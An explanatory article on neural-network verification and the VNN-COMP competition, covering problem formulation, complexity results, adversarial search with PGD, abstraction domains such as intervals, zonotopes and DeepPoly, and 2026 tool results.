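# Neural-network verifiers and the VNN-COMP competition: abstraction-based and optimisation-based methods

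## What a neural-network verifier is asked to decide

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network and a claim about its behaviour, and tries to determine whether the claim holds for every input in some set. The claim has to be mathematical, which rules out the one most people would want to check first, such as that a classifier correctly recognises dogs. Nobody can write down the condition under which a grid of pixels shows a dog, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People can write down narrower claims, such as that a small change to a picture leaves its label unchanged, that a loan decision ignores a sensitive attribute, or that a collision-avoidance system never recommends staying on course when another aircraft is approaching head-on.

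A verifier is given a network f that maps n input numbers to m output numbers, a set X of allowed inputs, and a condition P on the outputs. It must decide whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) states the problem this way, then rephrases it as whether there is a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) breaks P. In terms borrowed from solvers for Boolean logic, the answer is *sat* (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and *unsat* if none does, so *unsat* means that the property holds. A verifier may also report *unknown*, typically because its method was too coarse to decide, or run out of time (a *timeout*), and neither outcome shows whether the property holds.

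An *instance* consists of a network, an input set, an output condition and a time limit. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020 and compares verifiers on shared sets of instances. It uses the ONNX file format for networks and the VNN-LIB text format for properties.

### Two properties written out

Local robustness is a popular choice for image classifiers. Start from an image x that the network correctly puts in class t, and let an adversary change every pixel by at most ε. The allowed inputs then form a box around the image:

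X = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

The network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score, so the condition P is that yₜ > yⱼ for every other class j. A counterexample, here also called an adversarial input, is an input in the box for which some other class scores at least as high as class t. The boxes can be tiny. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of small vision transformers with ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

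The standard contrast is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of an early prototype made of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. The inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it lies, its relative heading ψ, and the two speeds. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to either side. The lowest score wins. Their third property covers an intruder straight ahead and closing:

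- allowed inputs: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, own speed at least 980 and intruder speed at least 960 feet per second
- condition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

This property's input box comes from the geometry of a dangerous encounter rather than from a reference input. The output condition also differs, because a counterexample must make the clear-of-conflict score lower than all four others, whereas an adversarial image only needs to make any one other class score higher than the true class.

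Katz and colleagues proved the third property on all 42 networks they tested. Their second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. The counterexamples were real, but the property was stricter than necessary. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of these networks. The verifier took 24 seconds to find an adversarial input within a distance of 0.05 of one test point, and 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025.

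### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this field use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs. Weighted sums alone would make the whole network a linear function, and its worst output over a box would be trivial to find. The kink at zero is where the difficulty comes from. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs already shows it:

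z₁ = x₁ + x₂
z₂ = x₁ − x₂
y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

Each ReLU is either on (its input is at least zero) or off, which gives four cases. In each case, y is a linear expression.

| z₁ | z₂ | y equals | largest y in this case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at the corner (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at the corner (1, −1) |
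| off | off | 0 | 0 |

(The corner points sit on the border between two cases, where a ReLU input is exactly zero and both expressions agree.) The output is never negative and never above 2, and it takes every value in between, so the true range is [0, 2]. Three properties of this network will serve as test questions:

- Property A, y ≤ 2.5, is true. The right answer is unsat.
- Property B, y ≤ 1.9, is false. The right answer is sat, with (1, 0) as one counterexample, since it gives y = 2.
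- Property C, y ≥ −0.5, is true. The right answer is unsat.

As an instance, property B needs two files. The ONNX file holds the network, that is, its operations and weights. The VNN-LIB file holds the input set and the output condition, and it describes the counterexample rather than the property. In the notation that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, use for version 1.0 of the format, it comes to this:

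```
; allowed inputs
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
; what a counterexample must do
(assert (> Y0 1.9))
```

According to Roy and colleagues, the two files are separate so that a verifier can work directly on the deployed model file instead of a translation of it. But the meaning of the property file then depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. The resulting ambiguity matters particularly for arithmetic, because deployed networks compute in finite precision, while verifiers often reason as if the numbers were real.

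### Soundness, completeness and the limits of testing

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that prints "unknown" on every instance is sound. A verifier is *complete* if it would settle every instance in its class given enough time, but it may still exceed a practical time limit. Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their method, Reluplex, are sound and complete, yet the implementation timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for their first property.

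Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the input that the verifier returns with it. The verifier provides no comparable evidence for an unsat answer unless it also writes out a proof.

Testing can therefore produce sat, for which a single counterexample to property B is enough, but it cannot produce unsat. Suppose a tester divides the square of allowed inputs into 100 equal cells and runs the network at the centre of each. The largest x₁ among the centres is 0.9 and the largest output is 1.8, so all 100 outputs are consistent with property B, even though it is false. About 2.6% of the square violates it, in a strip along the edge where x₁ is close to 1. A finer grid would catch this case but could still miss violations between its points, and ten values per pixel on a 28-by-28 image already make 10⁷⁸⁴ grid points. Ruling out violations between points requires a limit on how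 fast the output can change, which is a bound on the network rather than a test. Smarter searching does not solve the problem either, since, as Brix and colleagues note, an adversarial attack that finds nothing does not imply that the property holds.

### Why the exact question is hard

The table for the small network suggests checking every on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Within each pattern everything is linear, so finding the worst output is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs.

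There is probably no general way round this. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In other words, a counterexample is quick to check once someone has it, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a long list of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of those is 3-SAT: given a formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d),

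is there a choice of true and false for the variables that makes it true? The proof turns any such formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise, because the ReLU stops the sum from counting twice.
- "and" becomes a sum of the clause outputs. With three clauses the total is 3 exactly when every clause is true.

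A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 3 can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. But network inputs are real numbers, so the encoding must also force each one to be 0 or 1, and the published proof gets this step wrong. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for some small ε, required it to be at most ε, and claimed that only values near 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that every x between 0 and 1 passes. If every variable is ½, each clause adds up to 1½ and outputs 1, so even a formula with no solution appears to have one.

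Sälzer and Lange fix one half of the proof by requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½, which holds only when x is 0 or 1. They also fix the other half, since the 2017 proof did not show that a counterexample can be written with few enough digits to be checked quickly. In their version, one guesses which ReLUs are on and which are off, then solves a linear program to recover an input of reasonable length. With these fixes, the theorem holds. The encoding also has a practical use in a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, which consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas turned into networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the organisers know the correct answers in advance.

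Making the network simpler does not remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is still NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide with one input between 0 and 1. The hard families all have a growing number of ReLUs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit. Settling for an estimate does not remove the difficulty in general either. For the same narrow networks, *Fractal Gadgets* shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish a network whose smallest output is 0 from one whose smallest output exceeds 0 by a definite amount.

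A property holds for every input exactly when it has no counterexample. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies deciding whether a property holds for every input as coNP-complete, which makes deciding whether a counterexample exists NP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then some true properties have no short proof.

All of this concerns the worst case. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex had to consider both states for far fewer than 300 ReLUs along any one branch of its search. The theory still leaves tool builders with a choice, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes: a complete verifier can take exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one replaces the exact problem with a looser one that it can solve in polynomial time.

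### Approximating from outside and from inside

There are two ways to loosen the problem. Let f(X) denote the set of all outputs the network can produce from allowed inputs, which is [0, 2] in the small example. An *over-approximation* is any set that contains f(X), and an *under-approximation* is any set contained in f(X).

A quick calculation might give the over-approximation [−0.2, 2.3]. Every number in this interval is at most 2.5 and at least −0.5, which proves properties A and C. The interval does not decide property B, because it contains numbers above 1.9 but does not show whether any input produces them. A less precise calculation might give [0, 3], which still proves C but no longer proves A. Running the network on the inputs (−1, 0) and (1, 0) gives the outputs 0 and 2, which form an under-approximation. The output 2 refutes B, but running the network on more inputs, however many,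 would not prove A.

The usual division of verifiers into two families follows from this. An abstraction-based verifier passes a simple shape, such as a box, through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary to contain every possible output. The result is an over-approximation, so abstraction alone can prove properties but never produce a counterexample. An optimisation-based verifier tries to bound the maximum of y over X, and can do so from both sides. Any allowed input gives a value at or below the maximum, so a search among inputs may find a counterexample. A relaxation, which replaces the exact ReLU with looser constraints, gives a value at or above the maximum, and if that value is within the limit, the property holds.

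On this account, abstraction can only prove a property, while optimisation can prove or disprove it. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because the upper end of an abstract interval and an upper bound on the maximum output are both numbers that no output can exceed. The same arithmetic might therefore produce both.

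## Searching for an adversarial input

A single valid counterexample settles an instance as sat, so most tools look for one before they try to prove anything. An attempt also takes little computation, perhaps a few dozen runs of the network, while a proof can require splitting the problem many times and bounding every part. The runtimes that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition illustrate the difference. Six of the first 55 ACAS Xu instances are sat. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, solved five of them in about a third of a second each, but took between 11 and 99 seconds on each of the 49 unsat instances. It took 49 seconds on the remaining sat instance, presumably because a quick search missed the counterexample and Bright found it only during splitting.

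### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a number to push down, and for a verifier the natural choice is the *margin* m(x), which is positive when the network's output satisfies the property at x and negative when x is a counterexample. For local robustness, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use the smallest lead that the true class t has over any other class:

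m(x) = min over j ≠ t of (yₜ − yⱼ)

The minimum is correct here because one winning rival is enough. The third ACAS Xu property, where one score must beat all four others, needs a maximum instead. For property B, the margin is 1.9 − y. Attacks on image classifiers more often increase the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls the typical choice. The margin suits a verifier better because its sign shows directly whether an input violates the property, and it also works for outputs that are not class scores.

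With the margin fixed, PGD runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point x in the box of allowed inputs.
2. Run the network and compute m(x). If x is a counterexample, stop and return it.
3. Compute the gradient of m with respect to the inputs, with the same kind of backward pass that training uses.
4. Move every input by a fixed amount η in the direction that lowers the margin: xᵢ ← xᵢ − η · sign(∂m/∂xᵢ).
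5. Project back onto the box: if an input has left its range, set it to the nearest end of the range.
6. Return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, start again from a new random point.

Step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient because each input has its own limit, so moving one pixel less would not let another move further. With many inputs, these small coordinated moves add up. Suppose a score is the sum of changes to 3,072 pixel values (the size of a 32-by-32 colour image), each between −ε and ε. Signed steps push the sum to 3072ε. A random point in the box gives a sum whose standard deviation is only 32ε, so random sampling will practically never get near the worst case.

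*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes attacks that replace plain gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each input and often finds adversarial inputs sooner. The paper also warns that clipping inputs back into range can interfere with some descent methods.

### Property B, from two starting points

The search starts at (0.2, 0.1) with η = 0.3. At this point z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ = 0.1, both ReLUs are active, and y = 2x₁. The gradient of y is (2, 0), so the search lowers the margin by raising x₁ and leaving x₂ unchanged.

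| Round | x₁ | x₂ | y | margin 1.9 − y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |

The third step overshoots to x₁ = 1.1, and the projection brings it back to 1. The point (1, 0.1) is a counterexample, so the instance is solved.

If the search starts at (−0.5, 0.1), then z₁ = −0.4 and z₂ = −0.6, so both ReLUs are off and y = 0. Small changes to the inputs leave y at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the search never moves. The same happens from every starting point where both ReLUs are off. These points form a triangle that covers a quarter of the square. From nearly every other starting point, the search reaches y = 2.

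Restarting the search from several random points makes failure less likely. One random start fails with probability 1/4, so five independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024. Random sampling without the gradient steps would succeed much less often, because a point would have to land directly in the 2.6% of the square that violates property B.

The small network is unusually easy to search, though. If PGD reaches a counterexample from a fraction p of the starting points in the box, then k random starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1/1000, a thousand starts all fail about 37% of the time. Nobody knows p in advance, so a failed search does not give the probability that the property holds.

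Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that restarts can matter more than extra steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, it fell to 52.9%, though the comparison is not exact because an outside evaluator measured this figure on a subset of 1,000 test images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that just three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four datasets tested.

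A failed attack is stronger evidence that no counterexample exists when the search was more thorough, as two competition benchmarks illustrate. For the vision-transformer benchmark, the proposers dropped every image on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeded. No tool found a counterexample on any of the 200 remaining instances in 2026. For ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, the proposers instead adjusted the input ranges and output limits until a simple PGD attack failed. Three tools still found six counterexamples each among its 69 instances.

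### Searching without gradients

PGD needs a network that a program can differentiate, with gradients that point somewhere useful. SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, needs neither. It treats the network as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and its search has several stages:

- It spreads test points over the input box with a Sobol sequence, a list of points constructed to fill a box more evenly than random ones. If any of them is a counterexample, the search ends there.
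- Otherwise it takes the regions around the highest and lowest sampled outputs and refines them with particle swarm optimisation. A swarm of points moves through the box, each drawn towards the best place it has visited and the best place that any member of the swarm has visited.
- L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that respects the limits of the box, polishes the result. It builds an estimate of the function's curvature from its recent steps.
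- Finally it looks for counterexamples close to the optima with Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's decisions and not its scores.

The swarm stage would move a search off the flat part of the small network. The gradient is zero at (−0.5, 0.1), so a particle there can't use it to choose a direction, but another particle at (0.6, 0), where the output is 1.2, pulls it to the right.

This design grew out of an earlier, simpler tool, *BoxRL-NNV*, which Das (2025) describes. *BoxRL-NNV* used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into equal slices and takes one point from each slice. It drew 20 points per input, or 100 for an ACAS Xu network, and ran L-BFGS-B from the most promising region. On 50 ACAS Xu questions, it found 15 counterexamples, returned "unknown" 15 times and returned "holds" 20 times, taking a little over five minutes in total. The "holds"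 answers are not proofs because, like SobolBox's unsat answers, they are based on the range of outputs that the search reached.

SobolBox's low total understates its strength as a falsifier. It found 355 counterexamples in the main ("regular") track of the 2026 competition, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, which came first, but it entered only 11 benchmarks. On ten of them, it found 152 of the 165 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. On the other, a set of sentence classifiers called safeNLP, it found 203 of 662. A likely reason for the difference is safeNLP's time limit of 20 seconds. When its first stage finds nothing, SobolBox typically takes about 66 seconds on an ACAS Xu instance.

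The number of inputs is another limit. SobolBox returns unknown above 21,201 inputs, the most its Sobol construction supports, and evenly spread points become very sparse with far fewer inputs than that.

### How abstraction-based tools find counterexamples

An over-approximation such as the interval [−0.2, 2.3] does not give an adversarial input, because it does not show which inputs, if any, produce outputs above 1.9.

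Ren and colleagues describe a branch-and-bound algorithm that splits the problem and computes new bounds when the bound on the margin is negative, because the negative value may come from the approximation. The algorithm concludes that the property fails only if the bound is still negative after it has fixed the on/off state of every ReLU. The network is then linear on the part being checked, so the bound is exact.

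Tools built on abstraction therefore need some other source of counterexamples. The simplest is sampling. NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University that computes sets of reachable outputs, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and starts its set computations only if none of them breaks the property. The same group's newer Python tool, n2v, includes PGD. Their 2026 results make a fairly natural comparison of the two approaches:

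| Benchmark | Inputs | Found by NNV (sampling) | Found by n2v (PGD) | Found by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 12 | 32 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 10 | 35 | 38 |

Sampling did better than PGD with five inputs, but with thousands of inputs it found fewer than half as many counterexamples as PGD, as expected from the calculation with 3,072 pixels. The comparison is not controlled, because the tools differ in other ways too, and some of NNV's counterexamples may have come from its later set computations.

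An abstraction can also narrow the search for an adversarial input. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, represents sets as *zonotopes*, shapes in which each coordinate is a linear expression in a shared list of bounded variables. *Out of the Shadows*, the paper behind its method, describes the input set and the output enclosure as two projections, or shadows, of the same higher-dimensional space, so a constraint on the outputs also constrains the inputs.

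The small network is enough to show the principle. One valid abstraction of it is

y = x₁ + 1 + e, with the error e somewhere between −1 and 1.

If y is above 1.9, then x₁ must be above −0.1, because e can add at most 1. The search can therefore discard the 45% of the square where x₁ is −0.1 or less. The discarded part contains 99% of the triangle where PGD gets stuck, so the chance that a random start fails drops from 1/4 to less than 1/200. CORA repeats this kind of refinement, enclosing the unsafe inputs more tightly each time.

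Linear bounds can sometimes identify counterexamples without running the network. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, the output of the small network is at least z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. Every input with x₁ > 0.95 therefore has y > 1.9 and is a counterexample. *PREMAP* (2024) extends this idea to larger networks. It uses linear relaxations that take little computation to under- and over-approximate a *preimage*, the set of inputs whose outputs meet a given condition. It also repeatedly splits the input region to tighten the bounds. If the condition describes a violation, every point of the under-approximation is a counterexample. The interval [−0.2, 2.3] cannot yield an input because, unlike a linear bound, it does not show how the output depends on the input.

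NNV can also avoid approximation altogether. Its exact analysis divides the input set wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, until each piece has a linear formula, and it keeps track of which inputs belong to which piece. This gives every counterexample rather than just one. For property B the complete set is

x₁ > 0.95, or x₁ + x₂ > 1.9, or x₁ − x₂ > 1.9.

That is the same strip as before with a small triangle added at each end. The number of pieces can double with every unstable neuron, so NNV usually tries exact analysis last. Solvers that treat the question as an exact optimisation problem also return counterexamples as a by-product.

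### How much of the competition a simple attack can win

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple in 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline. It makes it possible to separate attacking from proving. It runs PGD first and, if that fails, computes output bounds by linear bound propagation, then once more with optimised bounds. If neither set of bounds proves the property, it returns unknown. It never splits an instance. One of its purposes is to show how much of the competition someone with modest hardware and no specialist knowledge can solve.

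SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, or 27% as many. PGD is stronger than the gap in counterexamples suggests. SuperSimple has no recorded result on six benchmarks, which account for 95 of the 175 counterexamples by which it trails. Another 45 come from SoundnessBench, which includes networks designed to make PGD miss the counterexamples. The two tools found the same number on eight benchmarks, including safeNLP, where each found 662.

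The table below gives the regular-track counts for all 13 tools. It also gives the totals without SafeNLP, because that benchmark accounts for more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples.

| Tool | Counterexamples (sat) | Sat without safeNLP | Proofs (unsat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 520 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 499 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 433 | 1,586 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 401 | 632 |
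| Bright | 1,022 | 363 | 1,026 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 345 | 544 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 425 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 963 | 318 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 898 | 259 | 878 |
| ACT | 759 | 174 | 799 |
| nnenum | 695 | 116 | 683 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 152 | 204 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 |

Agate includes an attack, and its developer attributes the zero to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples before they reached the organisers.

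The number of properties proved varies more between tools than the number of counterexamples found. Among the nine tools with the most counterexamples (sat results), the highest sat count is 1.3 times the lowest, while the highest count of proved properties (unsat results) is 3.6 times the lowest. Without the safeNLP benchmark, the sat ratio rises to 2.0, partly because Bright and CORA have results on fewer benchmarks, and the unsat ratio rises to 4.1. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where participation matters less, seven of the nine tools with results each found 31 to 33 counterexamples but proved between 0 and 127 properties.

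The traffic-sign benchmark is the clearest exception. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 36 of its 45 instances, Vibecheck on 22 and PyRAT on one, and no other tool has a recorded result. The benchmark's networks are binarised, which means that a sign function turns intermediate values into +1 or −1. A sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and plain PGD would get stuck from nearly any starting point, as it does in the triangle of the small network. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, so all the points on this benchmark came from searching.

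## Bounding the outputs by abstraction

When a search finds no counterexample, the verifier still has to attempt a proof. Abstraction-based verifiers use *abstract interpretation*, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The technique comes from program analysis, where engineers use it to show, for example, that a program never divides by zero. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks to prove robustness automatically, including for convolutional networks.

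The method needs an *abstract domain*, which is a family of sets that a computer can describe with a manageable list of numbers. Boxes are one such family. It also needs a rule for each kind of layer. The literature calls these rules abstract transformers, which have nothing to do with transformer networks. A rule takes one set from the family and returns another that contains every output the layer can produce from the first. If a is the stored description, γ(a) the set it describes, f the layer and f# its rule, then the rule is sound when

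f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every a.

The verifier starts from a set that contains X and applies the rules layer by layer. If every rule is sound, the final set over-approximates f(X).

Suppose a verifier has bounded the input z of a ReLU between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. The domains below handle both cases without losing precision, so at a ReLU they differ only in how they treat unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u.

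### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and nothing else. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the verifier sends the midpoints c of the intervals through as usual, and the half-widths r through with every weight made positive:

c′ = Wc + b
r′ = |W| r

Interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is exact for a single neuron.

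In the small network, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. These bounds prove property C (y ≥ −0.5) but leave property A (y ≤ 2.5) undecided. In fact, y cannot reach 4, because that would require z₁ = z₂ = 2, and z₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1, while z₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. The interval for y includes 4 because it is computed from separate ranges for z₁ and z₂, without accounting for the fact that both sums use the same x₂.

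Losses of this kind compound with depth, even without ReLUs. Applying the first layer of the small network twice turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so both values stay in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], because each application doubles every half-width. After ten applications, it gives [−1024, 1024], while the true range is [−32, 32].

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bounds as the fastest and least precise kind. Because they are fast, a verifier can compute them many times on smaller boxes. Agate produced its proofs in the 2026 competition by combining interval bounds with splitting the input box.

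### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of what neurons have in common. Each neuron is a centre plus multiples of shared *error terms* e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. For the small network, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so

z₁ = e₁ + e₂
z₂ = e₁ − e₂.

The layer's outputs are exact because a weighted sum of linear expressions is again a linear expression. Ten applications of the layer give exactly 32e₁ and 32e₂. To find a neuron's range, the verifier sums the absolute values of its coefficients, then adds that sum to the centre for the upper bound and subtracts it for the lower bound.

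An unstable ReLU breaks the pattern, since its output is not a linear expression. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced a verifier called DeepZ whose rule encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a slanted band:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

The top edge of the band joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The bottom edge is parallel to it and touches the ReLU at zero. The new error term e_new lets the output lie anywhere between the two edges.

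Both ReLUs in the small network have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½:

ReLU(z₁) = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃
ReLU(z₂) = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄
y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The e₂ terms cancel, which was not possible with intervals. Merging e₃ and e₄ into a single error e gives y = x₁ + 1 + e, the formula that narrowed the search for a counterexample to property B. The range of y is [−1, 3].

The richer domain tightens the upper bound from 4 to 3 but loosens the lower bound from 0 to −1. Property A is still undecided, and property C, which plain intervals were enough to prove, is now undecided too. The lower bound is looser because the band includes negative values wherever z is negative, down to −1 at z = −2, although a ReLU output is never negative.

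A tool can fix this in at least two ways. It can compute both ranges and take their overlap, [0, 3], which contains every true output because both ranges are sound. Alternatively, it can add constraints to the zonotope. Requiring the ReLU output to be at least 0 and at least z cuts the band down to a triangle, and the small network again gets [0, 3]. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) credits Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall with extending such *constrained zonotopes* to inequalities for network verification in 2024. All three are on the team behind PyRAT, a verifier led by the French research institute CEA-List.

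The amount of computation a zonotope needs depends on its number of error terms. A 32-by-32 colour image starts with 3,072 of them, one per pixel value, and every unstable ReLU adds another. The verifier stores the coefficients in a matrix with one column per error term. A weighted-sum layer multiplies each column by its weights, as it would an ordinary input, but doesn't add the bias. Propagating 3,072 error terms therefore takes roughly as much computation as running the layer on 3,072 images. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for such batches, and no step needs an outside solver. CORA also sends many zonotopes through the network together, which is useful once a verifier has split an instance into parts. In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues reported that DeepZ verified 97% of cases on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

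Memory can still run out. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) extends the zonotope with one private error per neuron, stored as a single number instead of a column of coefficients. Moving errors into these private terms would save memory but lose some correlations. Merging e₃ and e₄ above lost nothing because y was the last neuron. If a later layer had subtracted two neurons that both contained e₃, the merge would have stopped their shared part from cancelling.

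### Linear bounds for each neuron

The two edges of a zonotope's band must be parallel. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2019, drops this requirement. It gives every neuron a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound and an interval. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, treats this as a restricted form of the polyhedron domain that Cousot and Halbwachs developed for programs in 1978. DeepPoly limits the number of constraints it keeps, which can grow without limit in general polyhedra.

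For an unstable ReLU the bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the top edge of the zonotope's band. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1 (Li, Song and Li, 2026, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*). DeepPoly picks either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines: 0 if the interval extends further below zero than above it, and 1 if it extends further above.

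In the small network the two areas are equal. Choosing α = 0 gives

0 ≤ y ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

so the range is [0, 3]. This proves property C and leaves A undecided. With α = 1, the lower bound on y would be z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, and C would be undecided too. Choosing α well is an optimisation problem, and researchers who started from optimisation arrived at the same computation under the name CROWN.

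In the calculation above, x₂ cancelled because z₁ and z₂ were replaced by their expressions in x₁ and x₂ before any numbers were put in. DeepPoly does the same in deeper networks. It starts with the output as an expression in the last hidden layer, substitutes the bounds for that layer to get an expression in the layer before, and continues until only inputs remain. To get an upper bound, it substitutes the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs good bounds on every hidden layer, and must substitute back from each one to get them. For a network with L layers, this takes around L²/2 layer-by-layer steps, compared with L for intervals.

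Better engineering has reduced this computation considerably. The coefficient matrices in a convolutional network consist mostly of zeros, because each output depends only on a small window of inputs. The positions of the zeros often depend only on the architecture. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a framework that works out these positions once for a given architecture and generates a program that skips the arithmetic on zeros. The same program works for other weights and other input boxes of the same shape.

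Scepter completed a DeepPoly analysis of VGG-16, an image classifier counted here as having 13.6 million neurons. No competing DeepPoly implementation completed a network larger than a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. On GPUs, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.69 times as fast, on average, as auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN. On CPUs, it ran DeepPoly 87.4 times as fast as ERAN, an older analyser, and DeepZ 522 times as fast.

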